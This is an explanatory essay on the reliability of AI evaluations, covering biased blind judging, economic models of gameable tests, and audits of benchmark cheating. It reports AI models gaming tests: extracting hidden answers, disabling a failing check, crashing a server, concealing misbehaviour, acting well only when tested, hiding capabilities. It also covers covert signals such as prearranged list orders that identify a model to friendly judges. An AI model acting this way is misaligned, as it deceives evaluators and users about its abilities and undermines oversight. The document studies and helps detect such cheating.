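Suppose systems A and B are equally good, so an impartial judge picks each one half the time. Now suppose every judge wants A to win and can name the right author in 70% of pairs. Each votes for the answer she thinks is A's, so A wins 70% of the comparisons. Chatbot Arena reports its ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. For two systems that play only each other:

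rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(wins ÷ losses)

A therefore leads by 400 × log₁₀(70 ÷ 30), or about 147 points, although it is no better than B.

If only one judge in ten is partial to A, it wins 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50% = 52% of the comparisons, which gives a lead of about 14 points. In general, if a share *q* of the judges favour A and name the right author with probability *r*:

A's win rate = 0.5 + *q* × (*r* − 0.5)

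| Partial judges name the right author | Lead if every judge is partial | Lead if one judge in ten is partial |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 70 points | 7 points |
| 70% of the time | 147 points | 14 points |
| 90% of the time | 382 points | 28 points |

These rates include lucky guesses. A judge who is sure of the author in 40% of pairs and guesses in the rest will be right 70% of the time. If she were sure in 70% of pairs, she would be right 85% of the time, and A's lead with only partial judges would be about 301 points.

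Fourteen points can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model that scored only 17 points apart, yet four other models ranked between them. A 52% win rate is hard to distinguish from luck with fewer than about 2,500 votes. Even with more votes, the evaluator would see only that A was ahead, and might reasonably conclude that A was better.

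The usual standard for blinding in medical trials may be too loose for ratings. Someone who guesses right 60% of the time and wrong 40% has a Bang index of 0.2, which researchers often accept as successful blinding. If every judge favors A, that accuracy is enough to give A a 70-point lead.

The calculation assumes that all the partial judges favour the same system. If equal numbers favour A and B and recognise them equally well, the effects cancel out. An evaluator can also reduce the bias without improving the blinding, because in the formula halving the share of partial judges helps as much as halving their advantage over guessing. For example, she could recruit judges with no stake in the result and assign their comparisons at random.

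### Receipts in an answer

A company that enters a model usually has no reason to keep it anonymous and, like a voter with a vote to sell, may benefit from having it recognised. Ballot secrecy is therefore too weak a standard for blind judging, because it only protects voters who want to keep their votes secret. A receipt lets a voter prove how they voted, and the equivalent in blind judging is any mark that proves to a friendly judge which system wrote an answer.

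The simplest receipt, or proof of who wrote an answer, is the model's name, and Chatbot Arena discards votes on answers that reveal it. A prearranged phrase or order would get past that filter. For example, an answer that recommends eight books can list them in 40,320 ways, so a judge who sees the order they were expecting could be almost certain which model wrote it. A vote buyer can recognise a ballot in the same way, by a prearranged ranking of the candidates.

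A swap test could miss this kind of receipt. A guesser who doesn't know the prearranged order would see an ordinary list of books and might score 50%, while the friendly judge scored 100%. The hashed votes likewise looked random to anyone who did not know the phrase. The evaluator can therefore conclude from a low score only that this guesser, with what he knew, could not identify the authors.

Hirt and Sako require a fixed list of votes, which suggests that no filter can rule out receipts in free text. An evaluator could accept only a number or a choice from a list, but a program can usually mark those without a judge. She could also have another model rewrite every answer, which might destroy a prearranged phrase. Election officials do something similar when they re-encrypt a ballot, which changes how it looks but not the vote it contains. Nobody can do that to an essay, because a rewrite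 thorough enough to remove the author's habits may also change the essay's quality.

### Where the analogy fails

For blind judging, the definitions of secrecy in the theory of secret ballots are more useful than the cryptography. An election can show who voted but hides what is on each ballot, whereas a blind judge has to read the answers without knowing who wrote them. Officials can add up encrypted votes without anyone reading them, but a judge can't assess an encrypted essay.

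The judge sees the content, so its quality can still give away the author. If A's answer is better than B's on 80% of questions, a guesser who knows this can score 80% on the swap test by always naming A as the author of the better answer. If A's answer is always better, the guesser can score 100%. That case resembles the unanimous precinct, where the result reveals every vote even if the procedure is perfect.

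The swap test therefore needs pairs of answers matched on quality. If experts rate too few pairs as equally good, the evaluator can include pairs of unequal quality, as long as A's answer is better in half of them and B's in the other half. Guessing by quality then scores 50%, and anything higher must come from other clues. However, the matching is only as accurate as the experts' ratings, and the questions on which a weaker system does as well as a stronger one may not be typical.

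Matching also hides one way a biased judge can do harm. Suppose she can tell A from B only by the quality of their answers. If she favours A, she votes for the better answer, as an honest judge would. But if she favours B, she can vote for the worse answer every time, which gives B 80% of her votes. Blinding can't prevent this, because she has to see how good the answers are to judge them.

Judges who write their own prompts can favour a system without recognising it or voting dishonestly. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a model that is very good at Amharic, which other models cannot handle. A supporter can write every prompt in Amharic and honestly vote for the better answer each time. The researchers tested this on Arena data by adding votes on prompts in whichever language suited a model best. Each of the several attacks they tried, including this one, could raise a model by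 as many as 15 to 20 places. To prevent this one, an evaluator would have to control the mix of prompts, for instance by fixing how much each language counts towards the rating.

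## How should a test be designed when those tested adapt to it?

People and systems change their behaviour in response to a test. Developers train for the benchmarks that buyers look at, and when Wang and colleagues had benchmarks patched, BenchJack wrote new exploits. Economists study such problems as *information design*, which means choosing what a test will reveal, knowing that people will act on the result. Their models are simple, but they help to work out how much harm a leak does and whether a repair would still work once everyone has adjusted to it.

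### What a pass is worth

Suppose 1,000 candidates take a test and half of them have the skill. The test passes 90% of the skilled and 10% of the unskilled, so 450 skilled and 50 unskilled candidates pass. A candidate who passes therefore has a 90% chance of having the skill.

Now suppose 40% of the 450 unskilled candidates who would have failed find a shortcut and pass. These 180 bring the number of unskilled candidates who pass to 230, so the chance that someone who passed has the skill falls to 450 out of 680, or about 66%. Failing is also weaker evidence that a candidate lacks the skill, because the share of failed candidates who have it rises from 10% to about 16%.

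How much the leak matters depends on how harmful a mistake is. If an employer hires everyone who passes, gaining 1 from each skilled hire and losing 1 from each unskilled one, she earns 400 without the leak and 220 with it. If she loses 2 from each unskilled hire instead, she earns 350 without the leak and loses 10 with it, so she would do better to ignore the test.

A leak does even more damage when the skill is rare. If only one candidate in ten had the skill, the leak would lower the chance that a passing candidate had it from 50% to 18%.

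### Is a more informative test always better?

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell defined what it means for one test to be more informative than another. He described a test, which he called an experiment, by the chance of each result for each kind of candidate. Test A is at least as informative as test B if someone who had only A's results could reproduce B by changing some of them at random, which economists call *garbling*. Blackwell proved that A is then at least as useful as B to anyone, whatever decision they face and whatever they believed beforehand. Min-entropy leakage, by comparison, concerns only one decision, guessing a secret in one try.

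The leaky test is a garbling of the original, meaning that someone could reproduce its results by randomly turning 40.5% of the original test's fails into passes and 4.5% of its passes into fails. So nobody who relies on the results can gain from the leak.

Many tests can't be ranked this way. Suppose a strict test passes half the skilled candidates and none of the unskilled, while a lenient one passes all the skilled and half the unskilled. An employer who most needs to avoid bad hires will prefer the strict test, and one who most needs to avoid missing good candidates will prefer the lenient one.

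Blackwell's result also assumes that candidates behave the same way whichever test they take. If they don't, the more informative test can be worse. For example, suppose an exam would pass every skilled candidate and no unskilled one if nobody cheated. A pass is worth 100 to a candidate, and an unskilled candidate can cheat at a cost of 85 and look exactly like a skilled one. All the unskilled candidates then cheat and everyone passes, so the result gives no information about who is skilled.

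On the rougher test, which passes 90% of the skilled and 10% of the unskilled, cheating raises an unskilled candidate's chance of passing by 80 percentage points. That gain is worth 80, less than the cost of cheating, so nobody cheats, and a candidate who passes still has a 90% chance of being skilled. But if the cost fell to 70, every unskilled candidate would cheat on this test too.

More information makes a better test only under some conditions on how candidates respond. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes earlier work that found a sufficient condition for a tester to choose the most informative task, in a model where the candidate cares only about passing.

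### Tests designed to persuade

The person who designs a test may want a particular decision more than an accurate one. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and must report the full outcome to a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the investigation always finds the truth, the judge convicts 30. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60. She knows how the investigation works and that half the people she convicts are innocent, but she cannot tell which half.

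An AI developer who could design the benchmark would have a similar incentive to let through as many weak models as buyers would tolerate. Developers sometimes have a role in the tests their models take. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then advertised its o3 model partly on its score there. The funding stayed secret until o3's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the benchmark. This doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the questions or broke its promise. But buyers didn't know about OpenAI's role, so they couldn't allow for it the way the judge allows for the prosecutor's.

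Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor can't distort or hide the result, but companies on Chatbot Arena could test many variants and publish only the best. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops this assumption and studies reports that are sometimes honest and sometimes whatever the interested party wants. Suppose 10% of the prosecutor's investigations reported guilt regardless of the facts. An incriminating result would then mean only a 47% chance of guilt, and a judge who knew about the tampering would acquit everyone. To win convictions, the prosecutor would have to make the honest investigations more accurate.

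Someone who relies on a benchmark score should choose the test, or at least know who chose it. Before developers see their results, they should also commit to publishing them.

### Raising the pass mark

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies tests in which candidates can fake their quality at a cost. One example is the car makers who installed software that reduced emissions only during emissions tests. In the model, everyone knows what faking costs, and the cost rises with the distance between the true quality and the faked one. The tester commits to a test, and the candidate decides whether to fake.

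Suppose the quality of AI systems runs from 0 to 100 and a buyer wants those at 60 or above. Approval is worth 100 to a developer, and each point of faked quality costs 5. If the pass mark is 60, the developer of any system above 40 can profitably fake the missing points. If the pass mark is 80, a developer whose system is at 59 would have to fake 21 points at a cost of 105, which is more than approval is worth. A developer whose system is at 65 can fake 15 points for 75 and pass. The higher mark therefore lets through every system at 60 or above and none below.

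Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification*, because the systems that fake are good enough to deserve approval. They prove that the best test in their model must induce it. But faking wastes effort, and an honest developer with a system at 70 may fail. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) points out that a rule that gives nobody a reason to fake would spare participants this burden.

If faking is cheaper, the tester can't separate the two groups completely. The table continues the example under three assumptions: quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, developers can only fake upwards, and the buyer gains one unit for each point above 60 and loses one for each point below it.

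| Cost of each faked point | Best pass mark | Chance of approval at 60 or above | Chance of approval at 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 39% |
| 0 | None works | 0% | 0% |

When faking each point costs 2, a developer with a system at 59 could pay 82 for an approval worth 100 and gain 18. An 18% chance of approval without faking is also worth 18, so offering it removes the developer's reason to fake. When faking each point costs 1, the buyer also has to reject a fifth of the good systems, because guaranteed approval would tempt too many developers of bad systems to fake. When faking is free, the buyer learns nothing from the test and rejects every system, because the average system is below 60.

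This model suits some forms of gaming better than others. Collecting practice questions that resemble a benchmark takes more work the more a system's score has to rise, so a higher pass mark could deter weak developers. But the nine-line patch that passed all 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified takes the same effort for a system that can solve 400 tasks as for one that can solve none. No pass mark can separate those two systems, so the evaluator has to remove the exploit. The effort needed to game a test is also hard to know in advance, and it can drop suddenly when someone publishes an exploit.

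### When the buyer can see the faking

The buyer can do better if she learns how much faking goes on, even if she can't tell which systems faked. Perez-Richet and Skreta show this with a three-grade test.

Suppose a developer has 300 good systems and 900 bad ones, faking takes no effort, and the buyer gains as much from a good system as she loses from a bad one. On a pass-fail test, the developer disguises 300 of the bad systems as good. Half the systems that pass are then good, which is just enough for the buyer to accept them all, but she gains nothing on average.

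The three-grade test rates 200 of the good systems "strong" and the other 100 "borderline". It rates 100 bad systems "borderline" and the other 800 "weak". If the developer is honest, the buyer accepts the strong and borderline systems, 400 in all. If he disguises 300 bad systems as good, 200 of them are rated "strong", but bad systems then outnumber good ones in the borderline grade. The buyer sees that he has been faking and rejects every borderline system. The developer still gets 400 approvals, so he gains nothing by faking. The buyer's gain rises from zero to 200, out of a possible 300.

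When systems are either good or bad, the best test of this kind uses a continuous range of passing grades and always gives the buyer at least half of what she would gain from knowing the truth. She would get the full benefit if she could commit to rejecting everything whenever she saw any faking.

An AI evaluator could try something similar by publishing the rate of shortcuts next to the score, or by disqualifying developers who exceed a limit. But in the model, the evaluator measures the rate exactly. The audits of Cybench produced very different rates, partly because they counted different things, and a developer could dispute a penalty based on any of those rates.

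### Giving a gameable score less weight

In the falsification model, everyone knows how easily a developer can fake a score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, instead assume that people differ both in gaming ability and in their *natural action*, what they would do if nobody rewarded a high score. An observer sees one score that mixes the two. As the rewards for a high score grow, the score reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Showing the score to more people can also make it less useful to those who already relied on it, so researchers may learn less from a benchmark after investors start watching it.

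In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, which they first circulated the same year, Frankel and Kartik ask how much weight to give such a score. In a simple version of their model:

score = natural level + weight × gaming ability

estimate = weight × score + a constant

The same weight appears twice because people game a score more when it counts for more. Suppose natural level and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and the constant makes the estimates right on average. The average squared error, measured against the error from ignoring the score, is then:

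error = (1 − weight)² + weight⁴

| Weight | Error | How a tester might arrive at it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | She uses data from before anyone gamed the score |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | She keeps re-estimating from new data until the weight stops changing |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | She chooses the weight with the smallest error |

With a weight of 1, gaming makes the estimates as bad as if she had ignored the score. Re-estimating the weight lowers it to 0.68 and helps a lot, but she can do slightly better by lowering it further. A small cut from 0.68 barely changes how well she uses the scores she gets, and it makes those scores more accurate by reducing gaming. Once she has set the weight at 0.59, the new scores would justify a weight of 0.74, but she has to keep it at 0.59 because raising it would bring the gaming back.

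The correction is modest in this version of the model. Frankel and Kartik show in their slides that when the two traits are independent, the best weight is always at least 79% of the weight she would reach by re-estimating.

The operator of a leaderboard that combines several benchmarks could follow this advice by fixing a lower weight in advance for those that are easiest to game. Doing the same probably wouldn't help a single buyer, because developers would hardly notice a change in how she used the score, and she would only make her own choices worse. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about a bank that competes with many others.

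The weight buyers give a test may also affect developers without affecting what their models do during the test. Agents in the Cybench experiment tried shortcuts in a third of the runs that had no rule against them, and it's hard to see how the weight buyers give Cybench would have changed that.

Higher stakes don't always make a test less informative. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students in Brazil who took the same exam, either for a low-stakes assessment of their schools or for admission to top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider when the exam decided admission, which is consistent with rich students preparing more. But those scores also predicted students' university results better. The preparation, or whatever enabled students to do it, may have helped them at university too. In Frankel and Kartik's model, if the tester values gaming ability itself,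 the best weight on the score can be higher than the one she would reach by re-estimating.

### Testers who can't commit

All these remedies require the tester to stick to a plan, even when she would later prefer to change it. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study an employer who can't. She can hire a worker on probation, fire him or keep testing him at any time. A bad worker can behave like a good one, but only with continuing effort.

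If he does, the test can't distinguish him from a good worker. The employer therefore has to keep the test weak enough that faking isn't worthwhile:

chance of a pass per week × gain from being hired + chance of a fail per week × loss from being fired ≤ weekly cost of faking

Both the gain and the loss are relative to staying on probation. Cetemen and Dilmé call this limit an *information budget*. Suppose being hired is worth 100 more than staying on probation, and faking costs 5 a week. If the employer looks only for proof that the worker is good, she can pass a good worker at a rate of at most 5% a week, because at any higher rate a bad worker would start faking. A good worker therefore waits at least 20 weeks on average.

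They find that the employer almost always looks for only one kind of proof at a time, either that the worker is good or that he is bad. If she uses probation, she eventually makes the right decision but loses time. Otherwise, she decides at once and risks a mistake.

For AI systems, this favours a long series of modest checks over one decisive exam, provided that faking continues to put the model at a disadvantage. That might happen if the model has to work more slowly or give up some reward to look safe. But reusing a saved exploit takes almost no effort, so the information budget is close to zero when the model has one.

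### When a system knows it is being tested

A test can also reveal that it is a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI system and then decides whether to deploy another. The system gets a payoff of 1 if it is deployed and then takes an action that it prefers but the evaluator does not want. If the evaluator deploys the second copy only when the first behaves well, a system that can recognise the test will behave well during it, misbehave once deployed, and get the payoff every time.

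A model that can't tell a test from real use has to follow the same strategy in both. If it misbehaves with probability *d*, its chance of passing the test and then misbehaving is (1 − *d*) × *d*, which is never more than 25%. Hiding the test therefore removes at least three-quarters of the model's expected gain. Tests are difficult to hide in practice. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, identified BrowseComp after noticing how oddly specific a question was.

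Systems may also pretend to be less capable than they are. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, analyse this by assuming that a system can hide a capability but can't fake one. If more capable systems also share more of the designer's goals, she can then do as well as if she knew each system's capabilities and goals. A leaking test breaks the assumption, because a weak system can pass it and receive permissions meant for a strong system she could trust.

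### Reporting one trait and hiding another

A tester may want to report quality without revealing other facts, such as who wrote an answer. In *Privacy-Preserving Signals*, Strack and Yang (2024) call a report privacy-preserving if it leaves the probability of every protected fact unchanged. For example, a bank might want to predict whether applicants will repay a loan without learning anything about their race.

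One solution is to report each score as a percentile within its own group. Suppose short answers have quality scores spread evenly from 40 to 60, and long ones from 60 to 80. Anyone who sees a score of 70 knows the answer is long. If the tester instead reports only that the answer is at the 50th percentile for its length, it could equally be a short answer with a score of 50. Strack and Yang prove that any privacy-preserving report about a single measure like this is a garbled version of such percentiles, possibly reordered within each group. The plain percentile is the best choice if the user cares only about average quality.

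The percentile treats the 50 and the 70 as equal, which is a mistake if the longer answer really is better. The problem is worse if the protected fact is which company made the model, because percentiles within each company would put every company's average at 50. A leaderboard built from them could not show which company's models were better.

Blind judging needs a weaker condition, which Strack and Yang also cover. A report may reveal who wrote an answer, but only through a relevant trait such as quality. Among equally good answers, what the judge sees must be independent of who wrote them. The swap test checks this when the answers are matched on quality. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (Xu and Zhao, 2025) extends the theory to reports that may reveal a limited amount about a protected fact. This is a more realistic aim for free text, where perfect anonymity is probably impossible.

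These results assume that the tester knows how quality is distributed in each group and that the judge sees only the report. A judge who reads the full answer can still recognise its style. The theory also treats the answers as fixed, but a company could enter some deliberately bad ones to raise the percentiles of the rest. The tester could prevent this by calculating percentiles from an earlier set of answers that the company can no longer change.

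## Is finding a leak itself evidence of skill?

Evaluators usually try to remove the effect of shortcuts from a score, but there is a case for giving a system credit for finding a difficult one, since doing so shows some ability. Breaking into the grader to pass a programming test, for example, may be harder than the programming itself.

### The case for counting shortcuts

Some shortcuts take a lot of skill, of a kind that might well get a person hired in computer security. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, decrypted the BrowseComp answers. METR (2026) describes other examples in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

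Users also tend to care more about the result than the method. A programmer who finds a published fix in five minutes has served her employer better than one who spends a day writing her own. Evaluators can underrate a system by banning methods that people use at work. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI made this mistake in one hacking test. The instructions banned looking up "any additional information" about a flaw, although human researchers often download a program's source code to study it. The new instructions allow this.

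### Why the score still misleads

The main objection is that the score no longer means what people take it to mean. Messick used the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for consistent differences between scores that come from something other than the skill the test is supposed to measure. Such variance can lower a score as well as raise it, for instance when poor readers fail a test of subject knowledge because the questions are hard to read.

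Suppose model A solves 70 of 100 programming tasks. Model B solves 50 and passes another 20 by reading the hidden tests. Both score 70%, and B may be the better hacker. But if a buyer gives B similar work with no hidden tests to read, it will succeed only half the time.

The 70% is also not a good measure of B's hacking, because the extra 20 passes depend on how many tasks had an exposure and on B's willingness to use it. Model C might be just as good at programming and hacking but score 50% because it understands what the evaluator wants and leaves the tests alone. CAISI's *Background* points out that loopholes in effect penalise models like C.

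The evidence on whether stronger models take more shortcuts is mixed. CAISI cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear trend in its own hacking tests, but it counted attempts, which reflect willingness more than ability. In CAISI's Cybench logs, every model tried to guess the flag on at least one task, but none succeeded. Only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable models, passed by finding answers online.

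Messick conceded that deciding what is irrelevant is "tricky and contentious". Skill at explaining mathematics might not belong in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it does belong in a test of a broader ability that includes communication. A knowledge test that also demands good reading may suit an employer who only wants to predict performance in a job that requires reading. By the same reasoning, skill at finding published fixes is relevant to a job where such fixes exist.

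### From 11 hours to over 270

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on whether shortcuts count as successes. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model gets six runs at each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and security. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that may involve cheating, and several human reviewers decide how to score them. METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

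METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run on the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It usually marks such runs as failures, but it also calculated the model's time horizon in two other ways.

An invented example shows why the choice matters so much. A model passes 90% of one-hour tasks. In 100 runs of 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate on the long tasks is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If we discard the runs with cheating, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. With *p* for the chance of success, the curve is:

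ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(hours)

time horizon = 2^(*a*/*b*) hours

The one-hour tasks give *a* = 2.20. The value of *b*, which measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer, is 0.65 if we count cheating runs as failures, 0.48 if we discard them, and 0.34 if we count them as successes. The last column of the table gives the resulting time horizons.

| Runs with cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval | Invented example |
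|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 10 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 24 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | 91 hours |

In the example, 30 disputed runs raise the estimate from 10 hours to 91, although the model never attempted a task longer than 16 hours. The flatter the curve, the further we have to extend it beyond the data to find where it reaches 50%. METR had warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

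Each count also rests on a doubtful assumption. Marking cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done any of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer to a long task as equivalent to doing the work.

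METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It also judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

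OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion and had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Cheating on the other benchmarks would have made the model look stronger, so it can't explain why METR found the model unexceptional.

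### When should a crashed server count?

In CVE-Bench, the agent gets a description of a known software flaw and has to exploit the flaw to cause a particular effect on a server. The grader checks only whether the effect occurred. In one task from CAISI's internal version, the agent was supposed to write a specially formatted request that would send the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent the server a continuous stream of random data until it stopped responding. This is a generic denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server without needing any particular flaw.

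Hamin and Edelman report that models passed by crashing the server in this way in at least 4.8% of the benchmark's logs, far above the 0.3% for cheating on Cybench. But the internal version has only 15 tasks, and several had loopholes that more than one model found, so the rate could change a lot if CAISI repaired a few.

It is hard to blame the models, since CAISI's instructions had not told them to use the flaw. The public version, *CVE-Bench* (2025), even lists denial of service as a permitted goal for attackers. CAISI has since added a rule that an agent must exploit the described flaw. Under this rule, causing the effect another way ends the task and counts as a failure.

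The new rule makes sense if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can turn the description of a flaw into a working attack, because GPT-4o's flood of data is no evidence that GPT-4o can. A software company might need to know whether models can do this to decide how quickly it must repair publicly known flaws.

If the evaluator wants to know whether a model can take a server offline, the crash should count, but only as evidence that it can do this to a server as poorly protected as the one in the test. Many real services limit how much data a visitor can send, so the test server would need similar limits. She would also have to consider how much the model adds to what people can already do, because a beginner could have typed the single command GPT-4o used. Flooding a server doesn't help an attacker read its files or change its database, so the crash is no evidence of those abilities.

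### Buying a system and judging its danger

For someone deciding whether to buy a system, a score that is too high is usually worse than one that is too low. In one CAISI run on SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the program fail when some of its data overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. The model disabled the check instead, and its solution passed the tests. A customer would have received a program that still had the duplicates but no longer warned about them. AISI points out that cheating can most easily mislead users who have no good way to check whether the work succeeded.

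A shortcut doesn't always overstate a system's usefulness, though. CAISI asks whether the information an agent used would be available in the real setting the test imitates. A programmer fixing a new bug can't copy a fix that nobody has written yet, so her employer learns little from an agent's pass if it was based on a later version of the code. But a company that mostly needs help updating old software may have many problems that somebody else has already fixed, and it would want to know how well the system finds those fixes, as long as the company is allowed to use them.

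For someone judging danger, leaving out the shortcuts can be worse than counting them. The AISI model that tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems from an outside service was working on an impossible task, so it would score zero, but the attempt is more worrying than many successful runs. A criminal using a model won't care whether it follows a test's rules, and a model that escapes its developer's control won't necessarily follow them either.

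That doesn't make the higher score a good measure of danger, because the figure of over 270 hours includes credit for long tasks whose answers GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted. An AI system that was automating research would rarely find the answer to an open question in a hidden file, so those passes are weak evidence that it could do the research. They do suggest some ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, but an evaluator could measure that better with a separate test designed for it, with defences of known strength.

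Shortcuts are also evidence of what a model is inclined to do. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but found it somewhat reassuring that this was obvious enough for people to detect, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. This reassurance is limited, because catching obvious misbehaviour doesn't show that a developer would catch subtle misbehaviour.

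### One score or two?

A single score is easier to rank or compare with a pass mark, but the evaluator must then choose how to treat shortcuts. CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs when violations are rare, and automatically marking those runs as failures when violations are common. METR's results support the second part of this advice, because discarding so many runs produced a confidence interval of 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work.

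METR published two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours and 270 hours, and anyone who saw only one could have badly misjudged the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The two figures together show that the result depends mostly on how METR treats the cheating.

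The true level of skill can be below the strict score or above the lenient one, so two such scores are not reliable lower and upper limits. The strict score, like the solve rate on Cybench, can be too high if reviewers miss some of the cheating. The lenient score can be too low if a failed shortcut used up time the model needed to solve the task. On CVE-Bench, if a model crashes the server at once, the test can't show whether it could have exploited the flaw.

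Two models can also get the same pair of scores, say 50% without shortcuts and 70% with them, even though one copied answers from a public website and the other broke into the grader. A buyer might treat the two models alike, but someone responsible for security needs to know what the shortcuts were as well as how much they added.

Rescoring old runs can't show what a model would have done without the shortcut. To find out, the evaluator has to remove the shortcut and run the task again, as Anthropic did with its flagged BrowseComp questions. The score changed so little that one corrected figure was enough. New runs on repaired tasks could have shown whether GPT-5.6 Sol was able to do the long tasks without cheating, provided it didn't find another shortcut.

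## How reliable are the methods for finding leaks?

Audits of the same benchmark can report very different rates of cheating, as they did for Cybench. One reason is that methods for finding leaks prove different things:

| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit, or run a partial-input baseline | A system can score without the skill | A different exploit might work |
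| Review transcripts | A particular agent used a leak | The reviewer may have missed it |
| Plant a shortcut | An agent will take a shortcut of that kind | It may take other kinds |
| Remove the leak and rerun | How much the leak added to that score | The test may have other leaks |
| Compare with similar tasks from outside the benchmark | The model does better on the benchmark's tasks, for whatever reason | The difference may be too small to detect |

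### From exposure to credit

Shao and colleagues built HackDetect, a method for auditing finished runs. It checks whether the test exposed something that could earn marks, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result.

A program first picks out events that might matter, such as an agent opening a private file. A language model, usually GPT-5.5, then judges each event against the task's rules. The model can read the saved files but can't run anything, and it has to cite the records behind each link. A final check rejects the finding if those records don't exist.

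HackDetect does not count an agent that reads a hidden file without using it, or one that copies hidden labels but scores zero. It does not require the second link when the grader is at fault, as when WildClawBench gave full marks to an empty summary.

In one AutoLab task, the agent had to produce a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 16 numbers in order. The task description included the best known result, 60 comparisons, and the network that achieves it is public. The agent submitted that network with no sign of having searched for one, and got full marks. The records support each step in this account, but the agent may have remembered the network from its training.

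### What the rates count

Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The share of runs with a finding ranged from 0% to 67.0%, but these rates don't all measure the same thing.

| Benchmark | Findings | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 331 of 494 (67.0%) | Passing runs only |
| AutoLab | 24 of 36 (66.7%) | Tasks with an exposure, used or not |
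| SWE-bench Verified | 23 of 106 (21.7%) | Runs preselected as suspicious |
| SWE-bench Pro | 14 of 130 (10.8%) | Runs preselected as suspicious |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 8 of 85 (9.4%) | Runs preselected as suspicious |
| Terminal-Bench | 4 of 52 (7.7%) | Runs preselected as suspicious |
| WildClawBench | 6 of 105 (5.7%) | Runs preselected as suspicious |
| Four others with findings | 21 of 557 (1.0% to 9.5%) | Runs not marked as preselected |
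| Five sets with none | 0 of 820 | Runs not marked as preselected |

Two models made 960 runs on Frontier Science, of which 494 passed. The 331 findings are 67.0% of the passes but 34% of all runs. The AutoLab figure is almost identical but supports a much weaker claim, because it includes tasks that the agent solved honestly, such as the table-matching one. An ordinary sample of runs would probably give lower rates for the five preselected sets.

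The zeros also call for some caution. Four of the five sets come from internal test suites, which outsiders can't easily check. The fifth is MLS-Bench Lite, and Shao and colleagues themselves built working shortcuts for MLS-Bench tasks, including the one that used the order of the variables. A benchmark can therefore have exposures even if none of the audited runs used them.

### False alarms and missed cases

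To test HackDetect, Shao and colleagues labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand. In 38 of them, the agent had copied from the paper that contained the solution. HackDetect found 29 of these, so its *recall*, the share of real cases that a detector finds, was 0.76. It also flagged 2 of the 12 runs in which the agent had worked out the answer itself, and none of the 3 in which the agent had answered from memory without using any tools. Its *precision*, the share of its findings that were correct, was therefore 29 out of 31, or 0.94.

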